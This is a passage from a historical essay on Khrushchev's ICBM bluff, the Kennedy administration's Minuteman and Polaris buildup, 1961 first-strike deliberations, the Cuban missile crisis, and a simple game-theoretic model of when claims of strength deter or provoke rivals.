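However, in the same document McNamara described a cheaper protection against a surge. He was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, and the United States could have new missiles in silos about 26 months after ordering them. He was confident that intelligence would detect a Soviet buildup in time for him to respond. If he was right, he could have kept the factories ready and waited to buy the missiles.

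McNamara also wanted a large force so that the United States could answer a Soviet attack by striking the bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had not yet used, while holding back enough weapons to destroy its cities. This policy, called counterforce, requires more missiles as the enemy builds more targets. McNamara's list for 1967 had roughly 1,350 to 2,200 targets, including 400 to 1,100 Soviet ICBMs in hardened sites. He acknowledged that there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening its missiles.

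Even if those sites appeared, McNamara's force would destroy few of them. In the middle case of his own calculations, it would destroy 7 per cent of the hardened Soviet ICBM sites in 1967, while the larger force that the Air Force and Navy wanted would destroy 25 per cent. Either force would destroy about 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. McNamara used these figures to show that nearly $10 billion of extra weapons would bring little benefit, but he did not apply the same test to his own increases.

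### Bargaining over the numbers

The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos and 300 on railway cars by mid-1967. McNamara's 1,000 looked modest by comparison, and he had to defend it against people who thought it dangerously low.

The services disagreed about how many missiles and submarines to buy. For fiscal year 1963, McNamara proposed 100 more Minuteman missiles in silos. The Air Force asked for 600, but the Army and Navy wanted at most 100. The Navy asked for ten more Polaris submarines, and the Air Force wanted none. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7* (1961), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended no more than 300 additional Minuteman missiles and advised against choosing a final number yet. By September the Chiefs had agreed on 300. LeMay, in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, accepted that figure for the year but wanted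 money for parts that took a long time to make, so that the Air Force could still reach its higher goals.

All this looks like negotiation, and some people in the White House said so at the time. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2*, Smith wrote that force planning "is not a science" and left room for persuasion within and among the services. He added that any error should be on the conservative side, meaning too many weapons rather than too few. University of California Press describes *Politics and Force Levels*, the political scientist Desmond Ball's later book about the Kennedy missile programme, as a study of the whole buildup and the politics around it.

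The bargaining continued after 1961. In November 1962 McNamara was considering canceling Skybolt, a missile planned for bombers. The Joint Chiefs objected that this would weaken the force and brought up 100 additional Minuteman missiles as a replacement, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. By then nobody could argue that the United States was behind, and the Chiefs said instead that it needed a "clear margin of superiority".

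Public opinion mattered too. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* summarised the views of Kennedy's senior advisers, who worried, among other things, that McNamara's programme would seem too small. They described a widespread belief that security required "ever-increasing strategic missile forces and airpower". Kennedy had encouraged that belief in his campaign, and his government would now be the first to tell Americans that it was time to slow down.

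Existing orders were also a reason to keep building. Six hundred Minuteman missiles were on order by November 1961, and to cut the programme below that number, the president would have had to cancel contracts and reverse his own decision of eight months earlier. This cannot explain the next 400 missiles, because the government had not yet ordered them and could have chosen not to.

### Kaysen's case for half as many

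The economist Carl Kaysen joined Kennedy's national security staff in 1961 and became deputy to its head, McGeorge Bundy. Kaysen worked with Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, on an alternative to McNamara's plan. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said they thought the proposed numbers were "at least twice too high". They would have settled for 500 or 600 Minuteman missiles and between half and two-thirds of the submarines. He remembered McNamara asking for 36 submarines, but the figure in the 1961 papers is 41.

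Kaysen argued that a smaller force could do enough damage to deter the Soviet Union, even after a surprise attack. He also argued that the United States needed fewer weapons to strike Soviet forces, because it had just learned that those forces were smaller than it had thought.

Kaysen's dispute over deterrence was mostly with Alain Enthoven, an analyst on McNamara's staff. Enthoven drew a curve showing how much damage a missile force of each size could do. The first missiles destroy the biggest cities, so each later missile adds less damage and the curve levels off. Enthoven wanted to buy enough missiles to reach this "flat of the curve". Kaysen replied that the curve never becomes completely flat, so somebody still has to choose a point on it.

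A 1963 Defense Department table shows the expected results of an American retaliatory attack in 1969 with different numbers of Minuteman missiles and all other weapons held constant. The Office of the Historian prints the table with Kaysen's comments.

| Minuteman missiles | Soviet population killed, expected case | Soviet industry destroyed, expected case | Soviet population killed, pessimistic case |
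|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 57% | 17% |
| 600 | 59% | 70% | 18% |
| 950 | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 88% | 30% |
| 1,400 | 73% | 90% | 33% |

In the expected case, the United States could kill nearly half the Soviet population without any Minuteman missiles. It is hard to believe that any Soviet leader would have attacked if he expected to lose 47 or 59 per cent of the population, but not if he expected to lose 71 per cent.

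The pessimistic case gives McNamara's side more support. In it, 600 missiles add almost nothing, and a planner who insisted on killing 25 per cent would need 950, while one who thought 15 per cent enough would need none. Kaysen admitted that such thresholds were arbitrary and that nobody had any experience to base one on.

Kaysen attacked the pessimistic case itself. It required six separate things to go wrong together, including stronger Soviet defences, a larger Soviet force and less reliable American missiles. If each had an even chance of happening, which was generous to the pessimists, and all were independent, the chance of all six would be 1 in 64. Kaysen asked how much insurance the country should buy against a risk of less than 2 per cent. The weak point in his calculation is the assumption of independence, because analysts who were wrong about one part of the Soviet programme could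 easily be wrong about others for the same reason.

Kaysen lost even though he recalled persuading Wiesner, Bundy, the budget director and Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen. Taylor's memorandum to Kennedy from the time broadly confirms this. Taylor wrote that most of the advisers thought the force exceeded what could be justified "on purely military grounds", especially given the new intelligence. They asked, for example, why the 29 submarines already committed, which could threaten about 150 Soviet cities, would not be enough.

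Kaysen blamed the outcome on politics, citing the claims made in the 1960 campaign and the demands of the Air Force, which had not accepted the lower estimates. His interviewer told him that Enthoven thought the White House group had no idea of the other problems the Defense Department had to consider. Kaysen did not really dispute that, and said that a decision in Washington "is not merely the conclusion of a seminar".

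Kennedy also had much less to lose by buying too many missiles than by buying too few. An excess would waste some money, and few people would notice. But if he bought too few and the Soviet Union then surged ahead, he would have created a real missile gap after winning an election by warning of one.

By 1963 Kaysen had become less insistent. He thought 950 Minuteman missiles would do nearly as well as the 1,200 the Defense Department wanted, but *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* notes that he did not press for a cut. Stopping at 950 would have saved about $1 billion over five years but only $50 million in the next budget, and Kaysen did not want to give "Goldwaterism" a target. Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator, was likely to run for president in 1964 on a promise of stronger defence, and could attack Kennedy's Democrats much as they had attacked Eisenhower.

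In the same comments, Kaysen gave the best evidence that the goals did not depend on Soviet strength. McNamara had justified them by counterforce in 1961, mainly by limiting damage to the United States in 1962, and by the ability to destroy Soviet society in 1963. Over those two years, the number of fixed Soviet missile targets that planners expected fell from 925 to 550, but the American goal for all long-range ballistic missiles barely changed, from 1,987 to 1,972. Kaysen suspected that the numbers were the lowest the services would accept, and predicted that Enthoven would respond to his criticism by giving new reasons for the same numbers.

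The final force did end up slightly smaller. In December 1963 Gordon, the new budget director, questioned in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* whether the country needed any Minuteman missiles beyond the 950 already approved. By November 1965 McNamara was advising President Lyndon Johnson in *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* to stay at "the previously approved level of 1,000 missiles".

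### What McNamara and Johnson said in 1967

In a September 1967 speech on nuclear strategy in San Francisco, McNamara said that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more. The United States did not know whether it would, he said, so it built up a large arsenal as insurance. He said that it would not have needed such a big arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, but insisted that the decision was still justified. Some shortened versions of the speech leave this passage out.

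By McNamara's own figures, the United States had a considerable surplus of warheads. McNamara (1967) said in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* that 400 warheads could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He explained that planners had to prepare for "a worst plausible case".

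McNamara was already reasoning this way in February 1961, when he called for an "insurance philosophy" under which the United States would pay for production capacity it might never use. But in 1967 he was defending his own record, and uncertainty was a much more respectable reason for the buildup than pressure from the Air Force or an election promise. He did not mention that in 1961 he had been confident he would see a Soviet surge coming and have time to answer it, or that White House advisers had looked at the same uncertain evidence and recommended a smaller force.

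Johnson had made a blunter admission that March, at a private gathering in Tennessee. He said that satellite photographs had shown that earlier guesses about Soviet missiles were far off, and that the United States had been building things it did not need. A document released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, quotes him as saying that the satellites "let me know how many missiles the enemy has".

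Johnson was praising the space programme, which he had championed since Sputnik, and it suited him to stress how little was known about Soviet forces before satellites. He did not say which weapons had been unnecessary. His account fits the orders of the late 1950s and early 1961 fairly well, but not the later goals, which Kennedy approved after satellites had shown that there was no missile gap.

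### A buildup without the bluff

How many missiles would the United States have built if Khrushchev had still tested his missile and launched Sputnik, but had kept the rest of the programme secret and never claimed to have ICBMs in production?

The final force of Minuteman and Polaris missiles numbered 1,656. Eisenhower's last goals totaled 844, about half as many. Kaysen's alternative, applied to the planned 41 submarines, gives roughly 820 to 1,030. A president who trusted the September 1961 estimate and had no political obligations might therefore have stopped between 800 and 1,000.

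But without the bluff, the politics, the secrecy and Sputnik would have remained. The boasts probably did little to raise the American estimates, and those estimates barely affected the force goals. A reasonable guess is that the United States would still have built between 1,200 and 1,650 Minuteman and Polaris missiles, more likely in the upper part of that range, though perhaps somewhat more slowly than it did.

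This is a judgement, and the 1960 election is one reason it could be wrong. Without the bluff, Richard Nixon might have won that very close race. He would not have had to act on Kennedy's warnings, though he might have built just as much for reasons of his own. Khrushchev might also have been less willing to renew his Berlin ultimatum in 1961 if he had not spent years talking up his missiles, and a calmer summer would have made it easier for Kennedy to listen to Kaysen.

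None of these possibilities would have left the two sides equal. Eisenhower's goals alone would have given the United States 540 Minuteman missiles in mid-1964. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963.

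## What followed for the Soviet Union when the claims were exposed

On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. After that, neither Khrushchev nor the governments he had been trying to impress could assume that Washington believed his claims about Soviet missiles.

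A year after the claims were exposed, Khrushchev was in a crisis over Cuba that could have ended in nuclear war. By 1970 his successors had built, at great expense, the large ICBM force he had pretended to have. A weak Soviet Union that had never bluffed might have ended up in the same position, so we have to separate the effects of exposing the bluff from the effects of the weakness itself.

### Gilpatric's speech

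President Kennedy and the State Department approved the speech, and Time printed long excerpts. Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all ranges. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union could by striking first. Khrushchev had claimed a second-strike capability for the Soviet Union in January 1960, when it had one launch pad in service.

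Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value, but he did not say how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, explains that Kennedy wanted to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating over Berlin. Some officials also thought that silence had become dangerous. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, quote the State Department's Roger Hilsman, who warned that if Khrushchev went on assuming that Americans believed in the missile gap, he "would very probably bring the world dangerously close to war".

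The speech was meant for allies too. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said the speech related to Berlin and to discussions with NATO governments. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, American officials also briefed the NATO allies with pictures, expecting Soviet intelligence to hear of it. If so, they got around Eisenhower's old problem by showing their evidence to the people who mattered without publishing it.

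The speech did not end the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev had already dropped his deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city on 27 October, six days after it.

### The reply from Moscow

The Soviet Communist Party was holding its congress when Gilpatric spoke. It was already going badly for Khrushchev, who had quarrelled publicly with the Chinese delegates, and they had walked out. The organisers moved Malinovsky's speech forward to 23 October so that he could answer Gilpatric. He called the American's speech petty and said, to stormy applause, "The threat does not frighten us!" According to Kahan and Long, he also accused the United States of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack".

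Soviet leaders now claimed equality with the United States instead of superiority, but this change had begun before Gilpatric's speech. In February 1960 Khrushchev had called his country "the world's strongest military power", but by July 1961 he was basing his arguments on equal strength. The speech made it hard for him to claim superiority again. Even equality was a great exaggeration. Halpern judged that in 1961 the United States could still have devastated the Soviet Union with relatively little damage to its own territory.

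Malinovsky also strongly implied to the congress that Soviet forces were prepared to attack pre-emptively, that is, to strike an enemy who seemed about to attack. Halpern interprets this as a warning to the United States not to exploit its lead. He thinks Soviet leaders expected a threat to strike first to be more believable than their old claim that they could absorb an attack and retaliate.

The new threat, to fire at the first sign of an attack, was also partly a bluff, because the Soviet Union did not have an effective pre-emptive force either. But it was more dangerous, because an American president who believed it had more reason to fire early himself.

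Halpern lists other Soviet measures of 1961 as responses to the failing deception, including new nuclear tests, a larger published military budget and an end to the troop cuts. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, since the Soviet Union stopped the troop cuts in July, before American intelligence corrected its estimate.

### Talk of striking first while a gap was feared

A government that expects its rival to pull ahead has a motive for preventive attack. If Khrushchev's claims created that danger, we would expect Americans to have talked most about such an attack in the late 1950s, when they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years.

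Some did discuss striking first. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes a briefing that Colonel Brian Gunderson of the Air Force gave to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee in December 1958. This small, secret group studied the likely results of a nuclear war for the National Security Council. Gunderson acknowledged that American policy rejected preventive war, but he said the country did not have to suffer a surprise attack before launching its bombers. He said it could take the "initiative", by which he probably meant striking first after warning of an attack.

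The subcommittee's own proposals were mostly defensive. In 1957 it called for shelters, better air defences, protected missile sites and forces on constant alert. In these papers, at least, fear of a Soviet lead prompted demands for weapons and warning systems much more than for an attack.

### The meeting of 20 July 1961

Kennedy heard the subcommittee's annual report for the first time on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Colonel Howard Burris, Vice President Johnson's military aide, wrote a short record of the meeting, and historians have disagreed about what it shows.

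The American Prospect published the record of the meeting in 1994 and argued that generals and Dulles, the head of the CIA, had presented Kennedy with plans for an American first strike in late 1963. Burris wrote that the report assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963, preceded by a period of heightened tensions", but he did not state which side would attack. Kennedy asked how much damage a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. When he asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, Dulles answered that it would be much less effective because there would be fewer missiles. Kennedy ordered everyone present not to disclose even the subject of the meeting.

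The National Security Archive later obtained a partly censored summary of the report itself. It describes a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, beginning with submarine missiles fired at American bomber bases, and American retaliation. Between 48 and 71 million Americans die in this scenario, along with 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month. The Archive concludes that the article mistook a yearly analytical exercise for war planning, which other parts of the government carried out.

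The summary largely settles what the report was about. Burris's record supports the same reading, because Kennedy asked whether anyone had ever assessed the damage from a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union. He would not have needed to ask if the generals had just presented such an assessment. But Kennedy raised the idea of a pre-emptive attack himself, and the subcommittee's next two reports included American pre-emptive attacks.

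The July meeting also came too early to show how Americans reacted to Soviet weakness, because the agencies did not cut their estimate until September.

### Kaysen's first-strike paper

On 5 September 1961, Carl Kaysen, who would soon argue for half as many Minuteman missiles, signed a paper that depended on Soviet weakness. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961) began with the existing American war plan, SIOP-62. The full plan would send about 2,300 aircraft and missiles, carrying some 3,400 weapons, to targets across the communist countries and kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. Kaysen asked whether a president would really order this if Soviet troops beat back three Western divisions on the way to Berlin.

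He proposed that planners study a much smaller first strike against the forces that could reach the United States. An annex to the paper sketched how it might work:

1. **Targets.** The attackers would need to hit 88 aiming points: 46 for the home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 for the bases where those bombers would stop on the way to America, and 16 for ICBMs. The last figure allowed two points for each of at most eight missile sites.
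2. **Bombers.** The 26 stopover bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. About 21 of these lay close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough.
3. **Losses.** Allowing for a quarter of the aircraft to fail on the way, 55 would have to set out.
4. **Surprise.** They would spread out, fly in low under Soviet radar and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes.

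The annex put Soviet deaths from the first raid at probably not much more than 500,000, and possibly up to a million. The United States would hold most of its force in reserve and tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

This plan was conceivable only because the Soviet force was small and unprotected. More missile sites would have required more bombers, which Soviet radar would have been more likely to detect in time. If the Soviet missiles had been in hardened silos, the bombers could not have counted on destroying them.

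The paper acknowledged that there might be undiscovered missile sites, that some Soviet bombers might already be in the air, and that submarines might be at sea. It also acknowledged that Soviet radar might detect the raid early enough for most of the Soviet force to take off. The estimate of deaths left out what would follow if any of these possibilities proved true.

Kaysen also worried about false alarms. If the United States launched its bombers by mistake and then called them back, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. Once the bombers had left, commanders might therefore refuse to believe that the alarm was false.

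### How seriously Kennedy took it

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, gave the president a summary of the paper on 19 September. The same day Taylor sent the Joint Chiefs questions that clearly reflected the president's concerns, including whether a limited first strike was feasible.

On 20 September Kennedy met General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command. Power doubted the new, low estimates of Soviet missiles. He also advised that once the United States had located the main Soviet nuclear targets, it should strike first if nuclear war became inevitable. The brief record shows no reply from Kennedy to this, but he asked how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles. The answer, a week later, was up to three hours for crews on routine standby and five to ten minutes for crews on alert with fuelled missiles.

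On 10 October Kennedy and his advisers discussed what to do if fighting over Berlin escalated to the use of a few nuclear weapons. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, quotes him as urging them "to consider most seriously the option of an initial strategic strike of our own". Nitze thought that a limited use of nuclear weapons would tempt Moscow to strike first, and that the United States could "in some real sense be victorious" if it struck before Moscow did.

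Schwarz writes in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013) that Kennedy's administration "strongly considered" a first strike during the Berlin crisis. Burr says that Kennedy and key officials "briefly considered" a limited one, and that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons at all. The documents favour Burr's account. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan on 11 October and offered no limited alternative, and nobody has found a sign that Kennedy ordered one. Kaysen told WGBH that the White House staff dealt with specific problems, such as the war plans, and were not "a group of doctrine makers".

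These men were discussing what to do if a war over Berlin had already begun, and none of them proposed a preventive attack in peacetime. Kaysen also had a humane motive, as he wanted an alternative to killing half the Soviet population. Still, their discussion was more specific than anything Gunderson said in 1958. They had a target list, a number of bombers and some hope of success, because they had learned how few missiles Khrushchev had.

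Khrushchev had warned of this temptation in February 1959, when he defended his production claims. The events of autumn 1961 give his warning some support, but they also show the flaw in relying on a bluff for protection. The danger he feared was greatest when the bluff failed, which happened during a crisis he had started.

The temptation faded as the Soviet Union built real missiles. The subcommittee's 1962 report found that the balance would favour the United States after a war, whichever side struck first. In 1963 the subcommittee found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States attacked first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate". By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 ICBM launchers in service, according to the National Intelligence Estimate in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*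 (1963). That force, together with bombers and submarines, was apparently enough to deter a first strike.

### Missiles for Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had become a Soviet ally. From there they could reach the United States.

Kahan and Long think Khrushchev mainly wanted to repair the nuclear balance quickly. The United States was adding missiles fast, and American officials kept mentioning their superiority in public. Early in 1962 Kennedy said that the country must be prepared to use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. In June McNamara announced that in a nuclear war American forces would aim at military targets instead of cities. McNamara meant this as restraint, but a Soviet general could reasonably interpret it as a plan to destroy Soviet missiles before they were fired.

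Khrushchev could not catch up soon by building ICBMs, and he did not want to pay for a crash programme. But he had hundreds of working medium-range missiles, and by moving a few dozen to Cuba he could roughly double the number of Soviet ballistic missiles able to hit the United States. Halpern calls this an attempt to change the strategic situation "almost overnight". He thinks the missiles were meant to ease some of the pressure on the ICBM programme while it continued.

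Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba from invasion, and this fear was reasonable. The United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and it kept trying to weaken Castro afterward. After a National Security Council meeting in May 1961, Admiral Arleigh Burke noted a decision that "sooner or later we probably would have to intervene in Cuba", though not yet.

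Schwarz, drawing on the historians Sheldon Stern and Philip Nash, emphasises the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. These stood in the open near the Soviet border, so they were of little use except in a first strike. Other writers suggest that Khrushchev wanted a stronger bargaining position over Berlin, or a success to show his critics at home and in China.

Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the Jupiters would leave Turkey. These terms do not show why he had sent the missiles. He would have wanted such terms if he was defending Cuba, but they were also what he could most easily present as a success after failing to change the balance.

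The choice of weapons is better evidence of Khrushchev's motives. Soviet troops with short-range arms could have inflicted heavy losses on an invasion force, and they would have alarmed Americans much less than missiles that could hit Washington. Khrushchev's wish to repair the balance explains why he sent those missiles, while the threat to Castro helps explain why Cuba was willing to take them. Khrushchev probably wanted to protect Castro as well. Kahan and Long, like Halpern, wrote well before the Soviet archives opened, so they inferred their ranking of his motives from what he did.

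The effect of the exposure is harder to judge. The Soviet Union would have been behind in 1962 even if Khrushchev had never boasted. But until 1961 he had been content with a handful of ICBMs, partly because others believed he had more. Halpern attributes the urgency of the Cuban plan to an imbalance that "could no longer be concealed from the world". If Halpern is right, Khrushchev took the risk when he did because he could no longer rely on a bluff in place of real missiles.

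In August 1962 Kennedy's senior advisers told him in a report that Soviet leaders had acted cautiously while their strength "existed mainly in their opponents' minds", but might take more risks now that it was becoming real. Ships were already carrying the missiles to Cuba. The advisers were right to expect more risk-taking, but Khrushchev was probably acting from weakness.

The deployment also failed to intimidate the Americans. Kennedy's advisers knew that the United States could still retaliate despite the missiles, and McNamara reportedly said that "a missile is a missile", wherever it stood. But Kennedy thought the missiles would have seemed to change the balance of power, and that "appearances contribute to reality". Khrushchev had relied on the same idea when he exaggerated his ICBM force. This time it worked against him, because Kennedy was willing to risk war over how the balance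 looked.

Soviet deception made a compromise harder. Moscow had assured Kennedy that it was sending no offensive missiles, and he believed that nobody would trust American commitments again if he accepted the missiles in Cuba. He blockaded the island and prepared an air strike, and his brother Robert gave the Soviet ambassador what amounted to an ultimatum. At the end of October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

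### Building the real force

Construction for the Soviet missile buildup started before the humiliation in Cuba, so the humiliation did not cause it. By October 1963 American intelligence had found 18 Soviet ICBM complexes, and work on all of them had begun before December 1961. Soviet leaders must therefore have ordered many of them before Gilpatric spoke. They had always meant to deploy a better missile than the R-7, and they now had one.

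The programme then stalled in the summer and autumn of 1962. The State Department text of the estimate attributes the stall mainly to technical problems with both new missiles. Khrushchev had decided on the Cuban deployment that spring, so the stall cannot have caused his decision, although he may have known that the missiles were having problems.

After the crisis, Soviet leaders argued for months about what to do. Halpern believed that one group wanted much more money for the armed forces and heavy industry, though he called his evidence largely indirect. Khrushchev did not want to start another round of the arms race. He seemed to have won by the spring of 1963, and that December he announced a smaller military budget and a huge investment in the chemical industry.

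In October 1963, American analysts expected moderate growth, forecasting 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,400, exceeding the 1,000 Minuteman missiles the United States had settled on. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, US intelligence agencies now underestimated the Soviet force by about as many launchers as they had overestimated it in the 1950s. They did not foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

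Khrushchev did not make most of those sacrifices. His colleagues removed him in 1964, and the new leaders, soon dominated by Leonid Brezhnev, expanded the missile force and the conventional army together. The CIA history says that this policy would eventually "destroy the Soviet economy" and help destroy the country. That overstates the effect of one military programme, since Soviet farming and industry had many other problems. Khrushchev had bluffed partly to save money for housing and food, but the country eventually paid for the missiles.

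### Gains and losses

The bluff's best result was that it gave Khrushchev time. He avoided buying a large force of R-7s, and by the end of 1961 work had begun on the sites for a better missile. But secrecy alone would probably have given him most of that time, and there is no good evidence that the boasts deterred an attack.

Khrushchev also gained prestige, and for a while Western leaders took his demands more seriously. He lost much of this in 1961 and more in 1962. The Chinese accused him of "adventurism" for sending the missiles to Cuba and "capitulationism" for withdrawing them. The American promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of the Jupiters were real gains, but he risked nuclear war to get them.

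Halpern thought that by the end of 1961 Soviet leaders knew the deception had "backfired" by prompting an American buildup. He had no Soviet documents to show this, and he probably overestimated the deception's effect on the buildup, since the United States would most likely have built most of its missiles anyway.

The bluff probably left the Soviet Union worse off, mainly because of how Khrushchev used it. It encouraged him to press his demands over Berlin, and that crisis led Americans to study a first strike just as they discovered how weak he was. After they publicly exposed his weakness, he tried to make up for it by putting missiles in Cuba. If he had kept quiet about his missiles, he would still have been far behind in 1961, but he would have had less reason to start the Berlin crisis and less need to repair his position in Cuba.

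## When a claim of strength deters and when it provokes

A rival may respond to a claim of strength by backing down, arming or attacking. Its choice depends on how much it believes the claim and on what it could still do if the claim were true.

### Why rivals misjudge each other

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight, since war is destructive and both sides would usually be better off agreeing beforehand to the result that fighting would produce. One of his answers was that each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to misstate them. A state that seems stronger can get better terms, so rivals discount claims of strength, and even a strong state that tells the truth has trouble being believed.

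A rival has to guess whether a claim of strength is true. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) describes the resulting trade-off between risk and return. A state that demands more gets a better settlement if its opponent is weak but runs a higher risk of war if its opponent is strong.

Fearon also argued that shifts in power can cause war. A state that will be much stronger in five years cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even if both sides agree on all the facts.

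In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of rivalry. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and looks for weakness, so firmness stops it and concessions encourage it to demand more. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each sees the other's weapons as a threat. Firmness by one side then frightens the other into arming, which seems to confirm the first side's fear.

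A claim of strength can deter an aggressive rival, but it can provoke a frightened one into arming. Governments often cannot tell which kind they face, because both buy missiles. Khrushchev seems to have feared an American attack and also wanted the West out of Berlin, so Americans could find evidence that he was frightened or that he was aggressive.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A rival believes with probability *p* that the state making the claim is strong. It has three choices, each with an expected cost:

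- Doing nothing costs 100*p*. A strong claimant will do harm worth 100, and a weak one will do none.
- Arming costs 20 + 30*p*. The weapons cost 20 either way, and they reduce the harm from a strong claimant to 30.
- Attacking costs 30 + *Rp*. The attack costs 30 even if the claimant is weak, and *R* is the extra cost if it is strong.

*R* depends on when the claimed strength becomes available. If the claimant's weapons are already deployed and can retaliate, *R* is 200. Attacking then always leaves the rival worse off than doing nothing, so it never attacks. It arms when its loss from arming, 20 + 30*p*, is less than its loss from doing nothing, 100*p*, which happens when *p* exceeds 20/70, or about 0.29.

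If the claimant's strength is still to come, *R* is 10, because an attack now would meet little resistance. The rival still arms once *p* passes 0.29. But above 0.5 it attacks, because its loss from attacking, 30 + 10*p*, is then smaller than its loss from arming, 20 + 30*p*.

Khrushchev made claims about both current and future strength. He told the Supreme Soviet in January 1960 that the Soviet Union had duplicate launchers that could survive an attack, and his talk of serial production suggested that many more missiles were on the way.

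Suppose *p* starts at 0.20 and the claimant then carries out a demonstration, such as a missile test, which 90 per cent of strong states and 35 per cent of weak ones would manage. Out of 100 possible claimants, 20 are strong and 80 are weak, so 18 strong states and 28 weak ones carry it out. Since 18 of the 46 states that demonstrate are strong, *p* rises to 0.39. The rival arms itself, although the claimant is still more likely to be weak than strong.

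A second demonstration, equally informative and independent of the first, would raise *p* to 0.62. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, rounded to whole numbers.

| | *p* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.39, after one demonstration | *p* = 0.62, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 39 | 62 |
| Arm | 26 | 32 | 39 |
| Attack, strength deployed | 70 | 108 | 155 |
| Attack, strength still coming | 32 | 34 | 36 |
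| Cheapest choice | Do nothing | Arm | Arm if deployed, attack if coming |

If a boast that every state would make, strong or weak, replaces the demonstration, all 100 possible claimants make it. Only 20 of them are strong, so *p* stays at 0.20. Slantchev explains that if a bare assertion of strength, or cheap talk, could win concessions, weak states would make it too, so the opponent cannot take it at face value. A costly signal changes beliefs because fewer weak states can send it.

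In practice, boasts are usually somewhat credible, because the government making them may have a record of honesty or may hesitate to lie if it expects to be caught. But the example still broadly fits the American estimates, which changed much more in response to the Soviet missile test and Sputnik than to Khrushchev's speeches.

So far the rival has had nothing to gain from attacking a weak state, so there has been no attack to deter. Suppose instead that it would gain 10 by attacking a weak state but lose heavily by attacking a strong one with deployed weapons, so that its expected loss from attacking is −10 + 200*p*. It attacks when *p* is below 0.10, does nothing between 0.10 and 0.29, and arms above 0.29.

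A weak state in this position wants the rival to believe in its strength a little, but not too much. If *p* starts at 0.05, one demonstration raises it to about 0.12 and prevents an attack. If *p* starts at 0.20, the state is already safe, and the same demonstration only makes the rival arm. Khrushchev was probably closer to the second case, since Eisenhower's government had rejected preventive war before the missile claims began.

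### What the bluffer stands to gain

A weak state also has to weigh what it gains while others believe the bluff against what it loses afterwards. Suppose it gains 10 a year from the bluff and loses 40 when exposed. The bluff then has to last four years to break even. If the chance of exposure is the same each year, the bluff is worth trying only if that chance is below 25 per cent. Khrushchev's claims about ICBM production lasted just under three years.

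A state loses less when its bluff is exposed if it has used the time to build what it claimed to have, because the shortfall is then smaller. It loses more if its rival has armed in the meantime, since a rival seldom scraps new weapons after learning that the threat was exaggerated. McNamara's plan for 1,000 Minuteman missiles, for example, outlasted belief in the missile gap by many years.

Leaders may also value the gains and losses of a bluff differently than their countries do. A leader who faces removal next year has good reason to want the prestige now and let a successor deal with the consequences when the bluff is exposed, although Khrushchev was still in power when his failed.

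### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

A weak state can also say very little about its strength and refuse to let anyone check it. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this policy. A small power decides whether to pay for an advanced weapons program, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and a big power decides whether to attack.

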